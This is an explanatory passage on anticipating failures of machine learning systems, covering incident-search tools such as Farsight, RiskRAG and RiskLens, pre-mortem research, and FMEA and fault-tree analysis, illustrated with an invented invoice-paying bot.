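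After using Farsight, participants listed an average of 2.42 more harms on their own than before. Those who used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, while those who used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. In a separate comparison, 28 of the participants used both the guide and one version of Farsight, and they listed about four more harms with the software. The language model had suggested some of those harms, and the participants only had to accept them.

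To assess the quality of the harms as well as their number, seven researchers, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three ratings for each harm. They found no significant difference between the software and the guide. But the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance, scoring 0.14 for agreement on likelihood and 0.09 on severity. For example, when a participant suggested that a faulty summary could damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters scored its likelihood at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

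The study also can't show how much the incidents contributed, because participants used the whole tool at once. They rated the incident list lower than the other features, and some found the articles irrelevant or too generic. For a maths tutor, Farsight brought up articles about chatbots that make things up. For the toxicity classifier, it often showed a report about bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. This report was relevant, but participants had to work out the connection themselves. Some quickly saw that their own classifier could have the same bias, while others overlooked the report.

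### Adding model cards: RiskRAG

Besides news reports, model cards can also record what can go wrong with a model. These are documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limitations. For *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Only 14% of the cards discussed risks, and 96% of those had copied the risk section from another card. This left 2,672 cards with a unique risk section, to which the researchers added 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

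A user gives RiskRAG a description of a model, and it retrieves the most similar model cards and incidents. A language model, GPT-4o, then rewrites these as a list of risks. RiskRAG links each risk to possible uses of the model and to steps that would reduce the risk. Risks that apply to more uses, or that have already caused a real incident, rank higher.

Rao and colleagues tested the retrieval on 215 popular models whose cards listed risks, giving RiskRAG only the description of each model. When it used the ten most similar cards, it recovered 75% of the risks that the developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it produced matched one on the model's own card. With five cards, it recovered 71% of the listed risks, and 32% of the risks it produced matched. The researchers argue that many of the extra risks were valid and that the developers had left them out. When they read through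 the results for ten models, they found most of the extra risks relevant. A much simpler method, which compares how often words and phrases occur in two texts, did as well as the embeddings (75% and 21%). This suggests that much of the matching depended on shared vocabulary.

In the first user study, 50 developers wrote an email asking their manager for permission to use a model in recruitment. Of these, 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the original model card, and the developers rated it higher for covering a wide range of risks and suggesting ways to address them. They also rated relevance to the use case in the task, the study's closest measure of whether a past incident could happen to a team's own system. RiskRAG scored 4.27 out of 5 and the original card 4.04, a difference that was not statistically significant.

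A second study asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media company. Most preferred RiskRAG's report (58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals). Developers and designers gave better explanations for their choice after reading it. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading either kind of report, which may be good if they had been overconfident. The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so the study couldn't show whether anyone made a better choice.

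RiskRAG sometimes transfers a risk to a model it does not apply to. It listed spreading disinformation through misleading generated images as a risk of one model that could only read images and describe them in words. A person asking which conditions enabled the original failure would have noticed the difference.

### Comparing features: RiskLens

RiskLens, which appeared in November 2026, compares products and incidents feature by feature as well as by their texts. Its collection holds 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. GPT-4o labels each description with one value for each of eight features: technology type, model class, application domain (such as "finance" or "healthcare"), deployment setting, scale of operation, target users, mode of interaction and type of output.

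The software then scores each incident for a given product:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the weight given to a match. "Similarity" measures how close the two texts are, much as in Farsight, and b is a constant called the bias. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores, along with the features that match and a machine-written scenario of how something similar might happen to the product.

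To set the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance, matching application domain and exploitability. They averaged the six ratings and rescaled the result, so that an average of 3 became a target of 0.5. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the scores close to these targets. A match in technology type had the largest weight, 1.178, followed by application domain at 1.058. Mode of interaction had the lowest feature weight, 0.489.

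The researchers then asked 21 people with experience of AI, mainly graduate students and researchers, to assess the risks of a product of their choice. The participants drew a diagram of their approach, explored the incidents that RiskLens recommended, and revised the diagram if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, such as clarity and completeness. But the study had no control group, and people might well prefer their second attempt at a plan regardless of what they had read before making it.

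The participants' comments are probably more useful than their ratings. One noted that an incident about missing consent would not really apply to a company that had already obtained it. Others wanted to know which laws applied, whether the incident had affected vulnerable people, and whether a remedy was feasible. The researchers turned such comments into 13 new features, including existing safeguards, regulatory regime and failure mechanism, and retrained the model with all 21 features.

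### Surface similarity against shared mechanism

An example with invented weights shows why the choice of features matters. Suppose the invoice bot's builders score the two incidents from earlier using a weight of 0.8 for every matched feature, a weight of 2.0 for text similarity and a bias of −3.

The finance chatbot matches the invoice bot on domain, scale and users, and its text similarity is 0.6 because both descriptions mention suppliers and payments. Its sum is 3 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.6 − 3 = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.65. The trading program matches only on domain and has a text similarity of 0.3. Its sum is 0.8 + 0.6 − 3 = −1.6, which gives a score of 0.17. Of the two failures, only the trading program's transfers to the invoice bot. A team that read only the top of the list would study the chatbot and might never see the trading program.

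The team then adds a feature for the failure mechanism, with a weight of 2.5. The trading program and the invoice bot both have the value "commits money at speed with no limit on the total", but the chatbot does not.

| Past incident | Matched features | Text similarity | Score | Score with failure mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chatbot gives wrong payment terms | 3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
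| Trading program sends unintended orders | 1 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The trading program now comes first, but only because the new feature has such a large weight. If the weight were below 2.2, the chatbot would still come first.

In the real RiskLens, failure mechanism has a weight of 0.356, the tenth highest of the 21 features. Having a similar cost of mitigation counts for more (0.498), and sharing an application domain counts for more than twice as much (0.823). If the invented example used 0.36 instead of 2.5 for this weight, the trading program would score 0.22 and stay far below the chatbot.

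Mechanisms may still matter in practice. The weights were fitted to GPT-4o's ratings, and the six criteria for the original ratings included a matching domain but no matching mechanism. The mechanism categories may also be too broad. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the failure mechanism is "design flaw", which would fit a large share of the incidents in any database, so two incidents that share it may have little else in common.

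The formula also treats a missing condition differently from the reasoning by hand. The trading program's losses depended on several conditions at once, so removing any one of them could have prevented the disaster. In the formula, a missing condition removes only one term from a sum. If the company gave its bot an hourly limit, the main reason to worry about a similar failure would disappear, but the score would hardly change. Tang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a record of whether a safeguard exists does not show whether it would interrupt a particular failure.

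Matching features can still lead to useful cases from other fields. For Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The text comparison alone suggested a dispute about an image generator's training data. But for Out Of The Blue, a business intelligence service, GPT-4o preferred the text comparison's result, a case in which the company naviHealth used AI to deny patients insurance cover for further care, because both systems were involved in consequential decisions. RiskLens had recommended a case about ChatGPT's use of conversations as training data.

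A team using any of these tools can run a second search without industry terms. For example, the builders of "a bot that reads and pays supplier invoices" could search for "software that commits money many times an hour without approval for each transaction". The new description should match reports about trading programs more closely, and reports about chatbots in accounts offices less closely.

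### How good are the recommendations?

The main evidence for RiskLens is a comparison with text similarity alone. Tang and colleagues took 50 products that were not in the model's training data and had both methods list the five most relevant incidents for each. GPT-4o compared the two lists position by position, without being told which method had produced which incident, and chose RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For 150 later products, from November 2024 to June 2026, the researchers compared only the top recommendation, and RiskLens won 85.3% of the time.

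But GPT-4o had also assigned the features and supplied the ratings from which RiskLens learned, and a system trained to agree with GPT-4o will naturally do well when GPT-4o is the judge. Research on document search has found related problems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same language model reordered the search results and then graded them, and its grades were higher than those based on human judgements. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that language models generally rate documents as more relevant than people do. In a comparison between two lists, this general leniency would matter less than a preference that the judge shares with one of the methods, because leniency would benefit both lists. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), relevance labels from language models also led to a very high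 rate of false positives when researchers tested whether one search system was significantly better than another.

Tang and colleagues did check GPT-4o's judgements against a person's. One of them judged 50 of the pairs, a second checked the answers, and the human verdict matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (a kappa of 0.71, on the same scale of agreement as before). Even if GPT-4o disagreed with people in 14% of all comparisons and every disagreement favoured RiskLens, people would still have preferred RiskLens in about 72% of comparisons. RiskLens therefore probably does find more relevant incidents than text similarity alone, although 50 pairs is a small sample and the people who judged them had built the system.

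The version with 21 features won 224 of 245 comparisons, or 91.4%. The rise from 86.2% can't be attributed to the new features, because the researchers changed the judge's instructions at the same time. Under the new instructions, GPT-4o had to consider factors such as jurisdiction, affected groups and implementation, which many of the new features also describe. The researchers compared each version with text similarity, not with the other version.

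None of the studies of the three tools measured whether anyone prevented a failure. Wang and colleagues counted the harms people listed, Rao and colleagues asked people which report they preferred and assessed their explanations, and Tang and colleagues measured relevance and how people rated their own plans. All of these measures could improve without making a product safer. A more direct test would take products that later had an incident, give the tool only the incidents known before launch, and check whether it ranked a case with the same mechanism near the top. Tang and colleagues had later products and incidents, but they used them to ask GPT-4o about relevance and did not check what had gone wrong with the products. Even this test would not show whether the builders would have acted on the warning.

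### When the search finds no precedent

A search may also find no convincing match. Farsight then shows its neutral symbol, which a user could easily take to mean that the prompt is safe. By default, RiskLens returns the five highest-ranked incidents even if none is a good match, so the team may spend time on cases it learns nothing from.

Finding nothing is weak evidence because so few failures reach the public records. In the earlier illustration, one incident in 64 made it into a database. If ten payments offices had suffered the same failure, there would still be an 85% chance that the database contained none of them. After a hundred such failures, the chance would be 21%. The team may also have searched for the wrong words, or the record may lack the details that show the connection. Similarly, in the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues do not treat a missing link to a catalogue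 of known attack techniques as evidence that no such technique was involved.

A team can learn more about unknown failures from testing the system itself than from a search. Li and colleagues start from the Good–Turing estimate, which a biologist can use to estimate the chance that the next animal seen will belong to a species not yet observed. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of animals seen. Many one-off sightings suggest that there are more species to find.

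The same reasoning works for kinds of failure. Suppose the company tests the invoice bot on 1,000 real invoices, and three kinds of error each turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next invoice will produce a new kind of error is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. At 2,000 invoices a day, the company should expect roughly six such errors on the first day. It cannot get this kind of estimate by searching incident records, because they are not a random sample of what the bot will do.

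Developers tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks low enough, which makes the result too optimistic. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability, and this limit holds however often developers check and whenever they stop testing. On records of real work by coding agents, their limit was tighter than one based on a simple correction of the Good–Turing estimate.

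The guarantee holds only if the tests resemble real use, or if the developer knows how they differ and corrects for it. If all 1,000 test invoices come from American suppliers, the result does not cover German ones. The guarantee also limits only how often new failures occur, not how much they cost. A failure that affects one invoice in 100,000 could easily be missing from both the tests and the incident records, yet could still pay a supplier a hundred times over. To find such failures before launch, the team has to imagine them, which is the purpose of a pre-mortem.

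## Does a pre-mortem find failures that ordinary planning misses?

People who assume that a plan has already failed usually become less confident in it, and in some experiments they thought of more reasons for failure than people who used other methods. There is much less evidence that the extra reasons are correct or that the plans turn out better. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for projects of any kind, and nearly all the research on it comes from outside machine learning.

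### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting that takes place once a team has a plan but has not yet started work:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves.
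4. The project manager reads out one reason. The others follow in turn, each with a reason that nobody has given yet, until the team has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein describes a project to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

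In Klein's 2003 version, which the US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* summarises for its staff, people write for three minutes. The team then deals with the two or three most worrying items and leaves the rest for another meeting. Every three or four months, it reviews the list for early signs of trouble.

Contractors at US nuclear sites give participants up to 20 minutes to silently write down reasons for the imagined failure, according to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by their industry group, EFCOG. They write silently because the loudest people tend to dominate ordinary brainstorming and the others follow them. Participants then share one reason at a time, which also stops the first speaker from covering everything on the other lists.

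### Why assuming failure might help

One explanation is that when a leader announces that a plan has failed, people only have to explain why, whereas if the leader asks whether it might fail, they can argue about how likely that is. According to NWS's summary, Klein thinks that people who worry about a plan still unconsciously assume it will work, and so overlook some of its flaws.

The other explanation is social. Criticising a plan can look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader has asked for criticism. McDermott (2023) recalls a workshop at which Klein asked the audience for questions or comments about the agenda and nobody spoke. When he asked who had privately questioned it, people quickly raised their hands. They had noticed several problems but had not mentioned them when first invited to comment.

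If pre-mortems worked only by easing the fear of offending colleagues, they should do little for people working alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked students to judge a university's plan to respond to a security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. In the first experiment, with 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In the second, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups.

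This suggests that assuming failure can lower confidence without any change in what people are willing to say. But 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and confidence is not a good measure of the social effect. For example, the man who knew about the slow laptops already had doubts, and he voiced them because of the pre-mortem.

### The claim of a 30% improvement

Klein's article supports the method with a single experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Klein, imagining that something has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that Klein misstates the result. People who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality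 of the reasons, so the extra ones could all be wrong.

The mistake also appears in advice on machine learning. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the claim that people identify reasons "correctly". A later version, *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), drops that word but still claims a 30% gain in the ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes.

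### Later experiments

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions. In the study, students who did a pre-mortem, in which they assumed that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Neither change shows that the plan improved. If the original plan was sound, the students who lost the least confidence had judged it most accurately.

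Gallop and colleagues (2016) also assessed the quality of the risks. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both, and suggested more effective changes to the plan.

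The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks, and the pre-mortem teams were better at finding those risks. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a pre-mortem finds real failures that ordinary planning misses. But it covers only one case, and 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each method. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem did better than brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

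Researchers at Michigan Technological University measured how well people carried out their plans. In their study, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to complete six field exercises with little time to plan. The teams used a short pre-mortem for half the exercises and a standard military method of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. *Premortem light*, an earlier report on the cadets, adds that their plans were better when they used the pre-mortem. Since each team used both methods, differences in skill between teams are unlikely to explain the result.

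Two follow-up experiments compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine a worst-case scenario. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure or solutions that people gave, but they led people to different kinds of reasons. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from any exercise that makes people look for problems, whether or not they assume that the plan has already failed.

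Teams do not always fix the weaknesses that a pre-mortem finds. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long video game project. In an early pre-mortem, the teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons, yet few teams cut back their designs. The study had no comparison group, so the teams might have cut even less without a pre-mortem.

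The largest set of field data comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems there, which lasted three hours on average and identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 per session. The projects' risk registers ended up with 425 risks, of which 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 came from later activity-by-activity reviews of each project.

These figures show that even a long pre-mortem with many experts missed about a quarter of the risks that the projects eventually listed. The share of severe risks was about the same among those missed as among those the pre-mortems found. The figures do not show that pre-mortems work better than the later reviews, because the pre-mortem came first and any risk that both methods would have found counted as a pre-mortem finding.

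### Blaming outside causes

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) found in *Problems with Premortems* that pre-mortems may encourage people to make excuses. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or American football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome or skipped the exercise.

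The pre-mortem made people less overconfident, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, more and their own skill or effort less. People then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction, but those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it.

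A team that did the same could leave the meeting with a long list and no reason to change its design. AI researchers also seem inclined to place responsibility elsewhere. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 papers from a major AI conference that had asked authors to discuss possible harms. The papers commonly attributed harm to biased inputs, other people's engineering mistakes or malicious users.

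In their experiments, Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals thinking about their own performance, and a team reviewing a shared design may behave differently. Someone who would never blame their own work can still point out a weakness in a colleague's. But blaming a colleague is also a way to avoid responsibility, so a group could have the same problem in another form.

Imagining a failure with an outside cause can also lead to a useful change. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two pre-mortems by a six-person team designing a device that people with little computer experience could borrow from a library to reach a human tutor by video. Several of the imagined failures, such as an outage of the video service, were largely outside the team's control. The team decided that the device should detect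 an outage and tell the user that the problem was temporary and not the user's fault. In about an hour and a half over the two sessions, the team came up with 30 possible failures and 33 possible solutions, 15 of which nobody on the team had considered before.

Another remedy is to ask directly for causes that the team controls. McDermott recommends ending the session with two minutes in which everyone writes down what they themselves can do to reduce the chance of a fiasco. A stricter facilitator could accept an outside cause only if the speaker also names a team decision that let it do harm. For example, "the supplier changed its invoices" would have to become "the supplier changed its invoices, and we had nothing in place to check the amounts." No experiment seems to have tested whether either rule leads to more action, and the game developers' reluctance to simplify their designs suggests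 that writing down remedies is not enough.

### Evidence from machine learning

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of pre-mortems with machine learning teams. Other sources offer recommendations or success stories. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) suggests pre-mortems for AI in US defence and intelligence because they resemble the war games those agencies already hold. McKinsey's *Premortems* describes a technology company that was about to build an advanced analytics system for an aviation programme. The biggest problems the team foresaw were organisational, such as getting approval from senior managers and overcoming users' resistance to learning a new system. McKinsey reports that the plan became stronger but has no comparison to support this.

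*SIMMER* (2026) tested a similar idea by prompting GPT-5.4 to check for possible failures before it planned its own actions. Over 100 tasks, this reduced the average number of failures per plan by 1.48 compared with an ordinary prompt. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, or 0.18 per plan from an average of 0.55. The ordinary prompt included no such checks, so the result does not show whether assuming failure works better than other ways of asking for care.

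*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents criticise their plans before acting on them. The researchers warn that criticism without guidance can introduce new errors, because a model may invent problems. They compared successful and failed attempts at earlier tasks to identify three common planning errors for the agent to check for, such as accepting an answer without verifying that it meets every condition. On GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, the method solved 58% of the problems with GPT-4.1, more than the alternatives did. The agent could also revise its plan while working, which may explain some of the improvement.

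In both studies a model improved its own plans, which is different from helping people find failures in theirs. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) proposes something closer to a pre-mortem, in which several language-model agents play technical, financial, legal and organisational stakeholders. They list risks separately, merge the lists and rate each risk for probability and impact. A team could add such a list to its own, but we don't know whether it would contain serious failures that the people had missed. A pre-mortem also makes it easier for people to raise doubts without offending a boss, and that benefit does not apply to a model. Nor does a model have the clerks' knowledge of the payments office unless somebody supplies it.

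### Adapting the method to a machine learning system

Participants should know different parts of the system. EFCOG recommends representatives of every function and at least one "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to question its assumptions. For the invoice bot, the group could include the engineer who trained the document reader, the programmer of the software robot, the head of payments, a payments clerk, a buyer from the purchasing department and an auditor as the wild card. Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that the people at risk may neither build nor use the system, and recommend consulting them. Here, those people are the suppliers, so the company might invite one or ask the buyer to speak for them.

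It is hard to choose the right time for a pre-mortem. Early in a project, people feel less guilty about raising problems because the criticism is less likely to seem aimed at somebody's work. But a team that has not yet seen the model's errors knows less about how it might fail. It is probably better to hold two sessions, the main one when the design exists on paper and a shorter one after the first tests on real documents. Another may be worthwhile when the company retrains the model or gives it more authority.

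An ordinary pre-mortem has no prompts beyond the announcement of failure. A machine learning team may need some, because an engineer can easily think only of the model's accuracy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists sources of failure that could become questions for a second round of private writing:

- What changed in the incoming data, or in the other programs that the system depends on?
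- Who trusted the output and stopped checking it?
- Who noticed the problem but did not know whom to tell, or could not stop the system?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests imagining a system that succeeds technically but fails commercially, ethically or socially. The invoice bot might read every page perfectly and still drive suppliers away because nobody answers them when they dispute a payment.

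Sources differ on when to bring in past incidents. EFCOG suggests showing case histories of failed projects before the private writing, to help people accept the premise of failure. The 2022 guide to machine learning design puts the pre-mortem before the histories of related designs. Bettin and colleagues suggest letting people consult lists of known risks to supplement their own ideas, since a pre-mortem isn't guaranteed to find every risk. In high-hazard fields, they see the pre-mortem as an addition to more deliberate methods, not a substitute for them.

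No experiment seems to have compared showing a team past incidents before it writes its pre-mortem lists with showing them afterwards. Showing them afterwards seems safer, because somebody who has just read about a trading program that lost a large sum will probably write about runaway spending. The team can still add to its lists after reading the incidents. If people find it hard to imagine failure at all, the leader could open with a case from an unrelated field.

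The team also has to decide what to write down. The Atlantic Council (2017) warns that the results of a pre-mortem in government may leak, and describes sessions in a small trusted group with no written record. A machine learning team needs a written record if it wants the failures in its risk register. It could record each failure and the resulting change but not who raised it, which would protect the speaker, though not necessarily the company in a lawsuit.

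The Atlantic Council also warns that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. According to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein now teaches a variation that weighs the risks of a plan against those of doing nothing. If the invoice company did nothing, clerks would keep typing in every payment by hand, and they sometimes make mistakes too.

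### A session for the invoice bot

The six people from the invented company meet before the bot is built. The head of payments explains how it will work, then asks everyone to imagine that six months have passed, the company has switched the bot off and several suppliers are threatening to sue. Everyone silently writes down reasons for the failure for three minutes, then for another three with the questions about data, trust and oversight in front of them. They then take turns sharing their reasons and end up with 14.

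Some of these overlap. The clerk has written that the bot paid a credit note, a document in which a supplier reduces what the company owes. Credit notes look much like invoices, but the training documents included none. Paying a 500-dollar credit note costs the company 1,000 dollars, because it pays out 500 dollars and misses a 500-dollar credit. The buyer has written that the bot paid a reminder as if it were a second invoice.

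The team merges two reasons if one concrete fix would catch both, the same test it applied to past incidents. Li and colleagues specify that advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a fix. Here, the robot could hold any payment larger than the unpaid balance on the purchase order. That would catch both the credit note and the reminder if the company had already paid for the order, so the team merges them. After more merging, nine failures remain. Each person gets three votes, and the team starts with the three failures that receive the most.

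The auditor wrote down the failure ranked second. Payments above 10,000 dollars need approval, but after months without an error the approver clicks "yes" without opening the invoice. The screen shows only the amount that the bot read, so a quick look doesn't reveal a misread amount. The team decides that the approver must type in the amount from the scanned page before seeing the bot's figure. If there are ten such payments a day and each takes a minute, this adds ten minutes of work a day.

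The programmer describes a failure with an outside cause. The maker of the payment program changes the order of its supplier list overnight, and because the robot picks suppliers by their position in the list, it starts paying the right amounts to the wrong companies. Neither an hourly spending limit nor the new check against the purchase order would detect this. When the facilitator asks which of the team's own decisions made the failure worse, the clerk points out that only the IT department can stop the robot.

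Suppose a clerk spots a wrong name after ten minutes, but IT doesn't respond until the end of the second hour. At one payment every 18 seconds, the bot makes 400 payments by then, worth about 200,000 dollars. If the clerk could have paused the queue immediately, the bot would have made only about 33, worth roughly 17,000 dollars. Having the bot look up suppliers by account number would be a better defence against this update, and the programmer makes a note to do so. The team still chooses the pause button as its main change because it also helps with failures that nobody has thought of.

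| Imagined failure | Decision that allowed it | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| The bot pays credit notes and reminders as if they were new invoices | The robot pays whatever amount the reader finds | The robot holds any payment larger than the unpaid balance on the purchase order |
| The approver stops checking large payments | The approval screen shows only the bot's figure | The approver types in the amount from the scanned page first |
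| Payments go to the wrong suppliers for two hours | Only the IT department can stop the bot | Any clerk can pause the payment queue |

The other six failures wait for a second meeting.

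## How are foreseen failures turned into written preventive steps?

A pre-mortem produces a list of possible failures and some ideas for preventing them. The team still has to work out how each failure would happen, choose a preventive step and record how to check that it works. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and nuclear plants do this with hazard analysis, a family of methods for tracing how a system could cause harm. The three methods below analyze the invoice bot's decimal error in different ways.

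### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system and writes down each part's function, how the part could fail (the failure mode), what would happen as a result (the effect) and why it might fail (the cause). *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to 1949 and a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

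One part of the invoice bot is the document reader, and one of the reader's functions is to read the amount. The failure mode is an amount ten times too high, the effect is an overpayment, and the cause is an unfamiliar decimal comma.

Traditionally, the team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how hard the failure is to catch in time. The invoice team might choose 7 for severity and 4 for occurrence. It might choose 8 for detection, because most misread amounts would go unnoticed. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number (RPN):

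7 × 4 × 8 = 224

The team then adds the check against the purchase order. The reader makes as many mistakes as before, and each one that gets through costs as much, but the company catches far more of them. If detection falls to 3, the RPN becomes:

7 × 4 × 3 = 84

The detection scale is easy to get backwards. In the car industry, 10 means a failure is very hard to detect, but *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale on which 10 means detection is most likely. If a team used that scale and multiplied the scores to rank failures, the ones that are easy to catch would move up the list.

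### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Suppose the same company also runs robotaxis, and its engineers find a hazard that could kill a pedestrian. They score it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives an RPN of only 80. The misread invoices rank above this hazard even after the company adds the check. If the company acted only on RPNs of 100 or more, it would not address the fatal hazard.

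The scores are ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. A death, with a severity of 10, is worse than an effect with a severity of 5, but not simply twice as bad. The product also doesn't measure how much a preventive step helps. The check reduces the RPN of the decimal error by 62.5%, but if it catches 49 of every 50 misread amounts, it reduces the number of overpayments by 98%.

Multiplication also gives the three scores equal weight. Barsalou compares a failure scored 10, 6 and 2 with one scored 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, although one could kill somebody and customers would barely notice the other.

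AIAG (2008), an American car industry body, had already advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk. AIAG (2019) then announced a handbook, published jointly with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority. The team looks up its three scores in a table, which gives a rating of high, medium or low. Severity affects the rating most and detection least, so Barsalou's two failures are rated high and low. If a rating is high, the team has to improve the design or write down a strong reason why the existing measures are enough.

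A fatal hazard doesn't automatically get a high rating, because the rating also depends on occurrence and detection. For example, a severity of 9 with an occurrence of 3 is high if detection is 7 or worse, but a better detection score can lower the rating. The robotaxi engineers would be wise to also keep a rule from the previous approach, which, according to Quality Digest (2020), required attention to every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

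Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to see whether the new method would save work. Acting on every high and medium rating required about as many actions as acting on every RPN of 100 or more. The new method therefore seems to change which failures get attention more than how many do, although simulated scores may not resemble those of real products.

Some newer methods for AI still multiply ratings. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), for example, adapts FMEA to sort the failures of AI agents by severity, probability and exposure. A person reviews any failure at either of the two highest severity levels, which gives some protection against the problem with the pedestrian.

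### Fault trees

Barsalou notes that FMEA neglects failures that result from several events together. A fault tree is better suited to these. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA, which starts from individual components, with fault trees, which start from an unwanted event. The team works backwards from that event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the decimal error, the tree might look like this:

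- The company pays a supplier ten times too much. This requires both of the following:
  - The reader returns an amount ten times too high, because
    - the invoice has a decimal comma, or
    - a smudge hides the decimal point.
  - The purchase-order check does not stop the payment, because
    - the check is not working, or
    - the order has such a large unpaid balance that the wrong amount still fits.

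The last branch shows a gap in the team's plan. If a supplier bills the first 500 dollars of a 5,000-dollar order and the bot reads the amount as 5,000, the payment does not exceed the unpaid balance, so the check lets it through. The team could close this gap by having a clerk confirm the amount of every part payment.

A team that knows roughly how often each event happens can also estimate how often the harm will occur. Suppose the reader makes a tenfold error on one invoice in 1,000, and the improved check misses one such error in 50. The chance that an invoice leads to an overpayment is then:

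1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

At 2,000 invoices a day, the company would make one such overpayment every 25 working days, compared with two a day without the check.

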